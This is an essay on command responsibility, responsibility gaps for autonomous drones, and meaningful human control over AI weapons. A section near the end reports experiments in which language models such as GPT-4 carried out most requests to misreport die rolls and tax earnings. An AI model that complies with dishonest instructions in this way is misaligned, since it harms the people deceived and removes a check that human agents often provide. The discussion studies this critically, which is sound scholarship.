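Sartorio's principle also implies that Robinson's first premise is false if "contributing" to a crime means causing it by oneself, because each of the two officers can be responsible for the burning without having caused it alone. But the principle does not support convicting Reyes of murder. Nothing that happened after the prisoner's death caused it, so her locked drawer cannot be part of a joint failure that makes her responsible for the death.

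The amount of contribution Robinson requires is more problematic. He thinks it is enough that the superior's failure raised the risk of the crimes. Sartorio describes someone who shoots at an enemy and misses, just as a sniper acting independently kills that enemy. The shot raised the risk of the enemy's death, but only the sniper is responsible for it. Similarly, a commander who ignores looting may raise the risk that her soldiers will kill. If one of them then murders his wife's lover for reasons unconnected with the army, she did not contribute to the murder. A superior contributes to a crime only if the risk she raised is one that led to it.

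### What a superior should have known

Haas knew what his company was doing, but the "should have known" standard is meant for commanders who did not know. Critics think it harsh to make such commanders parties to murder. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška complained that the rule stigmatises a careless superior in the same way as the people who intentionally committed the crimes. The complaint seems strongest for genocide. That crime requires an intention to destroy a group, so it sounds absurd to say that a superior committed it through carelessness.

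Robinson answers that the careless commander is an accessory to genocide, not someone who commits it, and accessories need not share the purpose of the people they help. For example, someone who knowingly sells a rifle to a killer may want only the money. This avoids the absurdity of saying that the commander committed genocide through carelessness. But the rifle seller knows what he is helping with, and we still need a reason to blame a commander who doesn't know what her subordinates are doing.

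The Yugoslav tribunal avoided the problem by requiring that alarming information be in the commander's "possession", whether or not she had read it. Robinson thinks this test can clear commanders who are at fault and count against commanders who are not. A commander who tells her staff never to report crimes by their own side will possess no alarming information, so the test, read literally, acquits her. He compares her to a pilot who never switches on the warning lights. The test also counts against a commander who has a report on her desk, even if she has been fighting for her life for two days and has had no chance to open it.

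On Robinson's account, "should have known" requires a commander to make an effort to find out, not to know everything. She is guilty only if that effort would have succeeded and she fell far short of what anyone could expect. An officer like Reyes, who has just arrived amid confusion and has had no time to arrange for reports, has not been negligent in this sense, and neither has someone who lacked the mental capacity to do the job.

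Robinson compares two commanders to show how bad not knowing can be. Commander A insists on proper reports, learns from them that her troops may well commit crimes, and takes the chance, hoping nothing will happen. Commander B doesn't care whether her troops commit crimes, so she never asks for reports and learns nothing. B shows more contempt for civilians than A does, even though criminal lawyers usually treat a person who knows of a risk as worse than one who doesn't.

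The comparison is convincing about B, but she is an extreme case. Most commanders who fail to ask for reports are probably less heartless. Some are disorganised, or think that their deputy is dealing with it, and would be horrified to learn what had happened. Such a commander may have been grossly negligent and still be less to blame than A, who knowingly risked people's lives. Robinson accepts that the ranking depends on the facts, including why the commander did not know.

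B also differs from a *wilfully blind* commander, who suspects that his men are killing prisoners and avoids the camp so that he can truthfully say he never saw anything. He differs very little from a commander who knows, because his suspicion is the reason he stays away. B has no particular suspicion, so if we blame her as severely as him, it has to be for her indifference.

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have defended versions of a sceptical view on which B is to blame only if she at some point knowingly did wrong. On this view, someone who does wrong without realising that it is wrong is to blame only if they are to blame for their ignorance. That requires the ignorance to have resulted from some earlier failure for which they are to blame, such as not asking questions. They are to blame for that failure only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or were to blame for not knowing.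 The chain can end only in something they did while knowing it to be wrong, and Rosen thinks we can rarely tell whether it does.

The argument would excuse many commanders, especially those who learned their habits in an army where nobody asked about prisoners. It would also excuse civilians such as the railway worker in H. L. A. Hart's example, who plays cards and forgets about an approaching train. He may never have thought, "I ought to be watching the line, but I shan't." Yet most of us blame him, because watching the line was his job and he was able to do it. Antony Duff adds that what we notice reflects what we care about, so failing to notice something can show that we do not care about it.

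Robinson replies to the sceptics that a gross failure to require reports always involves a choice. This seems too quick. A colonel who spends the morning on fuel supplies has chosen to work on fuel, but if he never thought of the prisoners, he has not chosen to neglect them. Duff's reply is better because it does not require a choice. It does require the failure to come from indifference, so it makes a stronger case against Commander B than against a conscientious officer who was badly trained.

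Robinson limits his defence of the negligence standard to military commanders. Armies give young people weapons, teach them to overcome their reluctance to kill and make them loyal to one another. Even well-trained armies have often committed atrocities, so anyone in charge of one has an obvious reason to check on it. He thinks the gentler standard for civilians in Article 28 may therefore be justified, though he leaves the question open. But some civilians are in charge of dangerous institutions too. A prison governor's staff, for example, have almost complete power over people nobody else can see. A governor who never asks how prisoners were injured seems no better than a colonel who does the same.

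### The commander who set up no reports

Colonel Novak takes over a brigade in January. A staff officer offers to draw up a system for reporting harm to civilians, and she tells him it can wait. She knows it is her job to arrange one, but she finds the subject tedious and never returns to it. In March one of her platoons murders a farmer, and in June the same platoon murders a family of four. Novak hears of neither crime until a journalist calls her in July.

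Given what Novak knew in June, she could have done nothing about the platoon. If she is to blame for the family's deaths, her responsibility is derivative, because it rests on what she did or failed to do earlier, when she could have arranged for reports. Philosophers often call this *tracing*. Even Rosen and Zimmerman can accept it here, because Novak knew in January that she was neglecting her duty.

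Manuel Vargas has objected that tracing often leads back to a time when the person could not have foreseen the harm. In his best-known example, a teenager called Jeff sees that boorish boys are popular with girls, so he sets out to become like them and fully succeeds. Years later, as a manager, he dismisses some employees with a cruelty he doesn't notice. He seems to be to blame for how he treats them. But his cruelty traces back to a decision he made at fifteen, when he could not have foreseen that he would one day dismiss these employees, or anyone else.

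John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff did not need to foresee anything so specific. At fifteen, they argue, he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and dismissing employees cruelly is one way to do that. The strength of this reply depends on how loosely we may describe what he could have foreseen. Almost any teenager could foresee that his faults will hurt somebody some day, but that seems too little to make him responsible for every later injury.

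The reply works better for Novak than for Jeff. In January she could not have foreseen that this platoon would murder this family, but the purpose of the reports was to warn her if her soldiers began harming civilians. The murders in June were the kind of harm she had a duty to guard against. Vargas's objection would be more serious if we had to trace Novak's neglect back to her time as a cadet, when she first decided that other people should handle paperwork, but we don't, because she could have called the staff officer back on any day between January and June.

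It is harder to say whether Novak is to blame for the farmer's death. If she had set up the reports, his death would have been the first crime in them, and she would have read about it too late to save him. She is therefore to blame for the family's deaths in a way that she may not be for his. But she would be to blame for his in the same way if the platoon would have left him alone knowing that somebody would write down his name and ask how he died.

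## Machines that choose their own targets

Captain Iversen sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. If a pilot had chosen to bomb them, a court could have tried the pilot for a war crime, and we would have asked the same questions about Iversen that we ask about any officer whose soldier kills a prisoner. But there was no pilot, and Iversen did not know the column was there.

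In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses a case like this to argue that sending such weapons to war is wrong, because nobody would be responsible for what they did. In his version, the drone has full information and bombs the soldiers for something like reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or revenge for robots the enemy has destroyed, rather than by mistake. Himmelreich (2019), replying to Sparrow, uses a version in which the drone wrongly classifies the soldiers as a legitimate target. We can suppose that Iversen's drone made this mistake, though the difference between the two versions matters later.

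### Ruling out every candidate

Three years before Sparrow, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made a more general argument about machines that learn. He holds that the operator is normally responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manual describes, because the operator can then predict its behaviour. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Neither seems responsible for a machine that keeps changing its own rules during use. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted itself to the building's traffic, and a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do.

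Sparrow rules out the candidates for the drone one at a time:

1. The programmers are not responsible. They may have warned the army that the drone could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it will choose.
2. The commander is not responsible, because the drone chose the target and she did not control its choice.
3. The drone is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
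4. There are no other candidates.
5. So nobody is responsible for the bombing, although a person who had done the same thing would have been.

Sparrow adds that an army can fight justly only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks we owe our enemies at least this much respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He accepts that any war will involve some accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines and must find some other way to deal with the responsibility gap.

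The third step depends on what punishment is. Sparrow thinks that docking a robot's wages or locking it up would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person. Sending it to war in place of a soldier would then defeat the purpose of using a robot, since we would have to mourn it as we mourn soldiers. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this step, but most critics accept it and dispute the second.

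Sparrow supports the second step by comparing the drone with long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible for the decision to fire if they do. Sparrow admits that the same would be true of Iversen if the drone were merely unpredictable. But he thinks an autonomous drone is more than unpredictable, because her orders influence what it does without determining it. He concedes that the sense in which it "could" do otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious". He offers child soldiers as a parallel, because they make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not control them, but are too young to be responsible for what they do.

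Sparrow's parallel between drones and child soldiers counts against him. A warlord who gives rifles to ten-year-olds and sends them into a town seems as much to blame as anyone could be for the civilians they shoot. Even the autonomy doctrine would not excuse the warlord, because Glanville Williams limited it to intervening people who are old enough and of sound mind. Sparrow needs a kind of autonomy that takes responsibility away from the commander without giving it to anybody else, and neither children nor drones obviously have it. Schieman, who regards the drone as a sophisticated tool, objects that on Sparrow's strict account no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, because soldiers do not fight for ends that are strictly their own.

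But calling the drone a tool does not show that Iversen controlled it, and lack of control is still the usual explanation of the gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this explanation to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. Complete control is a demanding standard, since nobody has it over a dog or a car. Matthias cites Fischer and Ravizza on control but requires that people be able to choose among alternative actions, which is closer to the regulative control that Fischer and Ravizza consider unnecessary.

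### Control over a risk

Himmelreich grants, for the sake of argument, that responsibility gaps are bad and that responsibility requires control. He then argues that the commander has enough of it. On his account of *robust tracking control*, a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
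2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

He later applied much the same conditionals to Anne and her soldiers. He offers them as sufficient for control, not as necessary. Neither depends on the order's content or on what the commander wants, so she can control an outcome she never intended.

In Himmelreich's case *Command 1*, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb an enemy compound at a set time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it would bomb the compound in all similar situations in which she gave the order. It would not do so without the order, since Himmelreich assumes that no other commander is in charge of the same area. She therefore controls whether the weapon bombs the compound. So commanders can sometimes control what autonomous weapons do.

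*Command 2* is harder. The commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and then loses contact with it. It finds a target that it must attack immediately or not at all, and attacks. The target is in fact legitimate. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs this target, because in similar situations it would have bombed a different one, or none. Himmelreich therefore distinguishes two outcomes:

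- Outcome A: the weapon bombs this particular target.
- Outcome B: the weapon bombs some target or no target.

He calls A a *particular outcome* and B a *probabilistic outcome*. Every possible world in which A occurs is also one in which B occurs. The commander has control over B but not A, because the weapon might bomb something if she gives the order and will bomb nothing if she does not.

To show that this is enough for responsibility, Himmelreich describes *Random Killing*. A killer has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that will kill exactly one of them at random. It kills the first. The killer controlled whether one of the two died, but not whether the first did, and he is still undeniably responsible. Himmelreich thinks we can still say "the killer is responsible for victim 1's death", as long as we understand that his responsibility rests on his control over the broader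 outcome.

The killer wanted somebody to die, whereas Iversen wanted the drone to attack only legitimate targets. Himmelreich therefore adds *Failed Rescue*, in which the head of a mountain rescue team orders rangers to make a dangerous attempt to rescue a climber. The climber and one of the rangers die, though she hoped everyone would survive. She still has to answer for deciding to take the risk, but she may not be to blame, depending on what evidence she had and whether someone in her position should take such a risk. Himmelreich says the same about the drone's commander, who controlled a risk and has to explain why she took it.

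### Three claims that cannot all be true

It may seem that Iversen is responsible for the bombing itself, and not just for a risk. Himmelreich presents this objection as a trilemma, whose three claims are inconsistent:

| Claim | Who denies it |
|---|---|
| Iversen did not control whether the drone bombed this column. | Fischer and Ravizza, who require only guidance control |
| Responsibility requires control. | People who accept outcome luck, who base responsibility on a person's judgements, or who trace it to earlier choices |
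| Iversen is responsible for the drone's bombing this column. | Himmelreich |

By Fischer and Ravizza's test, Iversen had guidance control of the particular bombing. She decided to launch the drone by ordinary deliberation. If fog, say, had made its sensors useless, she would have left it in its hangar and it would not have bombed the column. We do not hold the drone's attack fixed when we imagine this, because the attack depended on the launch. The test requires only that the bombing would not have happened otherwise, not that it was likely. By the same reasoning, Edward the knife sharpener has guidance control of Giulia's cut finger. Iversen therefore meets the control condition very easily, and her responsibility depends almost entirely on what she could foresee and whether the risk was worth taking.

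There are three ways to deny the second claim. People who accept outcome luck think Iversen can be responsible for how things turned out even though she couldn't control it. Susan Wolf and Angela Smith connect responsibility with what a person's conduct reflects about them. If Iversen never asked how the drone recognises surrender, the bombing may reflect how little the answer mattered to her. Those who trace responsibility to an earlier decision would look at her decision to launch, as we looked at Colonel Novak's decision to do without reports. Himmelreich counts this third group as denying that responsibility requires control, but they only deny that it requires control at the time of the harm, and most people who accept the second claim could accept that too.

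Himmelreich rejects the third claim. He thinks it is intuitively clear that Iversen is responsible, but not *what* she is responsible for. Sparrow and people who hold that only a person's will matters would agree that she is not responsible for the bombing.

### What exactly the commander controls

"The weapon bombs some target or no target" is true whatever happens, even if the weapon stays in its hangar, so taken literally it fails the second condition and nobody controls it. Himmelreich avoids this by building deployment into both outcomes. But then Outcome B is that the weapon is deployed and bombs something or nothing, which just means that it is deployed, and nobody doubted that Iversen controlled deployment.

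In *Random Killing*, the killer makes sure that somebody dies, which hides the difficulty. Suppose instead that there is only one potential victim, and that the machine kills him one time in fifty and otherwise does nothing. The killer starts it, and the victim dies. The killer controlled only whether the victim "dies or does not die, with the machine running", which means he controlled only whether he started the machine. Yet we would hold him responsible for the death, not just for starting the machine. This version of the example supports the third claim, which Himmelreich rejects.

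His reply is better if we describe the outcome as a chance. With Iversen's order, there is a chance that the drone will attack people who have surrendered, and without it there is none. This outcome is more than the deployment itself, because the chance would be different with another drone, or with the same drone over an empty desert. The question for her is then why she accepted this much risk in this place.

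But being responsible for a risk is not the same as being responsible for deaths. Suppose another captain sends an identical drone over the next valley under identical conditions, and it harms nobody it should have spared. If both captains are responsible only for the risk, they are responsible for the same thing. Himmelreich can accept this, because he does not claim that results affect responsibility. The families of the dead may find it harder to accept, because they have a question for Iversen that nobody has for the other captain. Zimmerman's view that the unlucky person is responsible for more things, but is no more to blame, fits this case better.

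Himmelreich's own definition of a responsibility gap also creates a problem for his argument. He says there is a gap when a machine does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would be responsible. If he is right that Iversen is not responsible for the drone's bombing the column, and nobody else is either, the gap is still there. He has shown that she is responsible for something else, but Sparrow had already accepted that an officer is responsible for the decision to fire.

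He could answer that his strict standard excuses human beings too. A pilot whose bombs miss one time in ten lacks robust tracking control over whether he hits the column, so a human in the drone's place might not be responsible for the particular deaths either. This would close the gap only by denying a responsibility that almost everyone thinks the pilot has. It seems better to reject one of the first two claims and say that Iversen can be responsible for the deaths themselves, if they resulted from a risk she chose to take and could have foreseen.

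### Foreseeing a machine's mistakes

Suppose tests show that the drone wrongly attacks people in 2 per cent of its engagements. In any single engagement, Iversen can expect it to attack correctly. But if she sends it out for fifty engagements, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or about 64 per cent. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 50 × 0.02, which is one. By the thirty-fifth engagement, a wrongful attack is already more likely than not.

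Iversen still cannot foresee which people the drone will attack. Matthias considers such figures irrelevant to responsibility. In a footnote he says that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. This sets the standard for foresight too high. A man who drives home drunk every night does not know whether he will hit anyone, or whom, or when, but that does not excuse him. Iversen knows the type of harm, roughly how likely it is, and that the victims will be people who should have been safe. Himmelreich adds that we can expect more foresight from people when more is at stake, and when their job is to make decisions that affect others.

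People higher up can foresee more. A general who approves twenty such drones for fifty engagements each should expect about twenty wrongful attacks, and the chance of none is less than one in five hundred million. He can be virtually certain that his decision will lead to wrongful deaths, so he cannot claim to be surprised by the first wrongful attack. This does not make him a murderer, since a general who orders an offensive with ordinary artillery can be just as certain that some shells will go astray.

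The assumption of independence matters because the 2 per cent could instead come from a one-in-fifty chance that the software has a fault that makes the drone attack wrongly every time. The expected number of wrongful attacks in fifty engagements would still be one, but the chance of at least one would fall to 2 per cent, and if there were one, there would be fifty. A commander who knows only the average error rate cannot tell which situation she is in. If the errors are independent, she learns nothing new about the next attack from the first wrongful one, but if the software has the fault, every further attack will be wrongful and she should ground the drone at once. So a commander who keeps flying it without finding out why it went wrong is much more to blame for the second column than for the first.

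The figure may also be out of date, because a drone that learns in the field changes after it is tested. Tests of how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians would also reveal little about Sparrow's version, in which the drone recognises the surrender and attacks anyway. Himmelreich thinks that a commander takes the risk of this kind of error as well, and that it is foreseeable that things may go wrong. But knowing that something may go wrong is as vague as a teenager's knowledge that his faults will hurt somebody some day. If nobody had reason to expect a drone to take revenge, it is doubtful that Iversen should have expected it.

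Filler thinks the real ethical problem is unpredictability, not that machines cannot be responsible. He argues that the law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee what their weapons will do, and so rules out a weapon that nobody can reliably understand in the situation where they want to use it. This leaves little room for a gap in blame. Iversen may be to blame for using the drone if she did not know how often it made mistakes, and she is to blame for accepting the risk if she knew that it made too many. She escapes blame only if she knew the risk and it was reasonable to take, for instance because human patrols in the same region wrongly attacked people in 5 per cent of their engagements and leaving the region alone would have led to more deaths.

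### Whether an answer is enough

In that last case Himmelreich would say that Iversen is answerable, and that this is a form of responsibility. Whether it closes the gap depends on which human pilot we compare her with. A pilot who reasonably mistook the column for attackers would not be to blame either, and would owe the families much the same explanation. So when the drone makes a mistake that a reasonable pilot could have made, answerability may be all the responsibility a human would have had. But in Sparrow's version, a pilot who knew about the surrender would be a murderer, and an officer who can explain why she took a reasonable risk does not bear that kind of guilt.

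Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think there is more than one gap. As *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises them, there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain to those affected or to the public why the harm happened, or nobody in a position to prevent it. Himmelreich's reply shows that Iversen has to give an explanation, but it does not show that she can. She can tell the families why she sent the drone, but if its records do not reveal why it classified their sons as a target, she cannot tell them what they most want to know. A pilot could at least say what he thought he saw. Filler is more hopeful, because a system that records its options and its reasons for rejecting them may leave better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory.

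Victims may also want things that neither blame nor explanation provides. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) defends the worry about a responsibility gap on the basis of victims' right to a remedy, which includes reparations and a hearing before an independent body. It argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility because they divide the decision. Someone must appear at the hearing, but a state can pay reparations for what its weapons do without anyone being guilty, as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof suggests in her proposal for "war torts".

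In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend the use of such weapons in some wars and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question. A hypothetical case supports them. Suppose an army can guard a border either with soldiers who murder ten prisoners a year and are always convicted, or with drones that kill one prisoner a year by mistake, with nobody to blame. Sparrow's condition favours the soldiers, but a prisoner would choose the drones. Sparrow could reply that wars will get worse if nobody fears prosecution. That is a serious reason to want someone responsible, but it depends on how many people die under each option, and in this example the drones kill fewer.

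### Along the chain of command

Sparrow considers each candidate for responsibility separately and finds each unsuitable. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, objects that armies already distribute responsibility among people who make decisions at different levels and limit the freedom of those below them. He argues that if autonomous weapons operate within this system, their creators and their civilian and military superiors can be responsible for what the weapons do.

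This describes most real disasters better than the idea of a single culprit does. An engineer may have left surrender out of the tests to meet a deadline, a minister may have bought the drone knowing this, and a general may have sent it to a front where the enemy was collapsing and many soldiers were likely to give up. Iversen, who launched it, may have been told none of this. Each of the other three can be fully to blame for their own part, since there is no fixed amount of blame to share out. But if everyone took care and each accepted a small and reasonable risk, no one at any level is to blame, though several people may have something to explain.

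An army may also distribute responsibility unfairly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest the system, usually its operator, takes the blame for failures the wider organisation caused. Sparrow feared that armies would punish commanders for what they could not control, and Iversen is at some risk of this because she is easier to find than the engineer and her name is on the launch order. Schieman expects everyone involved to bear heavier burdens of foresight and competence. He finds a future in which many of us share the blame for killings by machines more frightening than one in which nobody is to blame.

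### Machines as subordinates in law

If the drone counted as Iversen's subordinate, prosecutors might be able to use the law on commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that such a weapon can count as a subordinate. One of their examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. The facility had no connection to the wider internet, so the operators could not communicate with the worm after releasing it. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that soldiers also make independent decisions, but within an organised system of command that limits them. In their view, commanders control weapons through the same system, but by technical rather than personal or institutional means.

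Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, raises three objections. The first is that effective control is a relation between people. Judges look for it in a commander's power to promote or discipline, which cannot apply to a drone. Commanders can withdraw a drone or limit where it flies, but they can do that with any weapon they have. Her second objection is that a superior is liable only if a subordinate has committed a crime, including its mental element, and a machine cannot have a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that a superior can be liable even when the subordinate has an excuse, such as mental illness, so the outward act should be enough. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine could ever meet the mental requirement. Her third objection is that commanders have a duty to punish subordinates, which they cannot carry out against a drone.

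The third objection is less decisive than it looks, because part of the point of punishing soldiers is to stop them from reoffending, and grounding or reprogramming a drone can achieve that. Spadaro's simpler solution is to treat the drone as a weapon and look at the people who build, program and operate it. Their superiors can be liable for failing to prevent or punish these people's crimes. But an operator who could not have known what the drone would do has committed no crime, so the operator's superior is not liable either. Spadaro thinks this changes after the first malfunction, because both are then on notice, and the superior may have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed.

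*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that, under the Rome Statute, knowing what a system can do does not show that a commander should have known what it was about to do, and that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm. On this reading, Iversen was not on notice from the beginning just because she had read the drone's specifications. That seems right for a rule about crimes that forces are committing or about to commit, but it matters less morally. Iversen had the test results before the launch, when she could still have cancelled it, and they were warning enough of the risk.

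Lawyers also disagree about whether to change the rules. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that the existing forms of liability must change because they assume that humans commit the crimes. Spadaro doubts that extending superior responsibility to machines is necessary or useful, since it would convict people as superiors for carelessness and so increase the mismatch between their fault and their legal guilt. Bo, replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that wartime mistakes, whether by AI or by people, need not always leave gaps in accountability.

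### Machines that do as they are told

So far the drone has done what nobody wanted. Machines also do what their users want and would rather not say. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in 13 experiments. In the first two, with 597 and 801 participants in the United States, people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so that reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die had shown. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. How they instructed the program made a large difference:

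| Who reported, and on what instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | about 95% |
| A program followed exact rules that the participant wrote for each roll | about 75% |
| A program learned from honest or dishonest examples that the participant chose | about 50% |
| A program followed a dial that the participant set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

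Participants who turned the dial to profit never had to tell the program to lie, but they still had control. The program raised the reported total towards whatever the dial setting required, so cheating followed their choice reliably enough to meet Himmelreich's standard. They resemble the mafia captain who tells associates to "get rid of Collin" knowing how they always respond. Giving vague instructions made the participants more comfortable with cheating, but they were just as responsible for it.

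In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model, and 975 others acted as the human agents. The people giving instructions did not ask the model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the humans. But *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that humans carried out 42 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while the model GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. The humans who refused did so even though complying would have earned them a bonus. When the task was to declare earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross, the rates were 26 per cent for humans and 61 per cent for GPT-4.

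GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied. The most effective remedy was adding a sentence to the user's instructions that forbade the model to misreport the rolls under any circumstances. General reminders about honesty did much less. All these models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The stakes were also only a few cents, and someone willing to lie about a die roll might not be willing to have a prisoner shot.

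Sparrow's argument about gaps concerns a machine that disobeys a decent commander, while the experiments point to a problem with one that obeys a wicked commander. Such a machine leaves no gap, because the commander is to blame for what she ordered, but it removes a protection for the victims. When an officer orders a patrol to shoot a prisoner, each soldier can refuse, and in these experiments more than half of the people who received a plainly dishonest request did not carry it out. A commander who replaces the patrol with drones because soldiers might refuse has done something wrong before she gives any order to shoot.

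## Meaningful human control

Captain Iversen's drone bombed soldiers who wanted to surrender, and nobody had approved the attack. Many governments and campaigners think armies should prevent such cases by keeping *meaningful human control* over their weapons. Roughly, the principle as stated by the campaign group Article 36 is that people, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so be morally responsible for them. Ministers and engineers can accept this principle and still disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

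In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. An operator who only presses a button when a light comes on takes part in every attack, but may lack the information or options to influence it. Even someone who does influence the outcome may lack meaningful control if they cannot understand what the machine can do.

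### Treating the machine as part of the decision

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, which requires that an act come from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza were mainly thinking of a process inside one person's mind. Some philosophers of mind hold that thinking can extend into tools and surroundings, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly propose treating an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act, which means the weapon has to respond to reasons too.

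This is a large change, because Fischer and Ravizza require only that the outcome be sensitive to the act, and Iversen's launch of the drone easily passed that test. Under the new standard, we must also ask how the drone would have behaved if the people on the road had been attacking, or had been children.

| | Fischer and Ravizza | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|
| What must respond to reasons | The person's own deliberation | The people and the machine together |
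| What links the process to a person | The person has come to see it as their own and themselves as a fair target of blame | At least one person understands the machine and that others may fairly blame them for its effects |
| What happens between act and outcome | The outcome must be sensitive to the act | The machine must respond to relevant reasons and facts |

### Tracking

The *tracking condition* requires a decision-making system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and people must be able to verify that it is. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer beat Nadal in what you think is this year's Wimbledon final, but rain has stopped the match and the BBC is showing last year's. Federer does go on to win this year. Your belief that he is champion is true and well supported, but it does not track the result,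 because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

For a system that looks for children at a target, tracking requires that:

1. if no children were present, the system would not report any; and
2. if children were present, it would report them.

These conditionals resemble Himmelreich's, but his connect the commander's order with the outcome. A missile that always hits the coordinates it receives gives the commander robust tracking control over whether it hits them. But if a family moves into the building at those coordinates after launch and the missile hits it anyway, the missile has not tracked a fact that mattered. No sensor is perfect, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a reasonable threshold of reliability, which may differ with the purpose.

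A system can also give the right answers by tracking the wrong thing. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, apparently without error. Most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the program was only detecting snow. Iversen's drone could have had a similar flaw. If the soldiers who surrendered in its tests always waved white flags, it might have learned to spare people with flags. It would then have passed every test and still bombed a column that had laid down its weapons but had no flag.

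Tracking requires good sensors, but the system must also respond to changes in what people have reason to do. If a ceasefire began at noon, Iversen would no longer have any reason to attack enemy soldiers, but a drone that was out of contact might still identify them correctly and bomb them at one o'clock.

Whether a system tracks the facts can depend on who is using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel for the old crew, who know about the error and allow for it, but not for a new crew that has not been told. An officer who takes over a drone from a colleague is like the new crew, and a careful handover may improve her control as much as a better camera would.

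### Tracing

The *tracing condition* requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

The second part adapts Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that people see themselves as fair targets of blame. Its name comes from tracing in cases like the drunk driver's, where the same person makes the earlier choice and performs the later act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases where several people make the earlier choices and a machine performs the later act.

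They illustrate this with the pilot of an airliner that has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. Before flying, the pilot should check that the cockpit will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. If she skips the check and later cannot avoid a collision, she may be responsible for it. But she also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them neglected their work, that person may be responsible instead. The designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check unreasonably difficult.

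A general with autonomous weapons would have much more to check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslav tribunal. The list includes whether civilians are nearby, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could take it over, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and how well its operators are trained. The legal writer Mark Roorda thinks commanders keep sufficient control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that nobody needs to approve each attack as it happens, but they doubt that commanders will be able to judge all these things just because a procedure requires it.

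They describe a case in which the tracing condition fails although nobody means any harm. In a version with Iversen's drone, the programmers know that it recognises only white flags, but feel no responsibility for its use because they assume commanders will decide where it is safe to use. Iversen knows that people will blame her for what the drone does, but her training was poor and she thinks it recognises any kind of surrender. The condition fails because nobody both understands the drone and accepts responsibility for it.

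The definition may still be too easy to satisfy. Suppose an engineer understands the fault, feels responsible and warns the army in writing, but the army ignores her. She meets both parts of the condition, yet she can't stop the flights. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say elsewhere that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. The definition ought to include that ability. Otherwise, a system could count as being under meaningful human control because of someone who can't control it.

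### A car and a white truck

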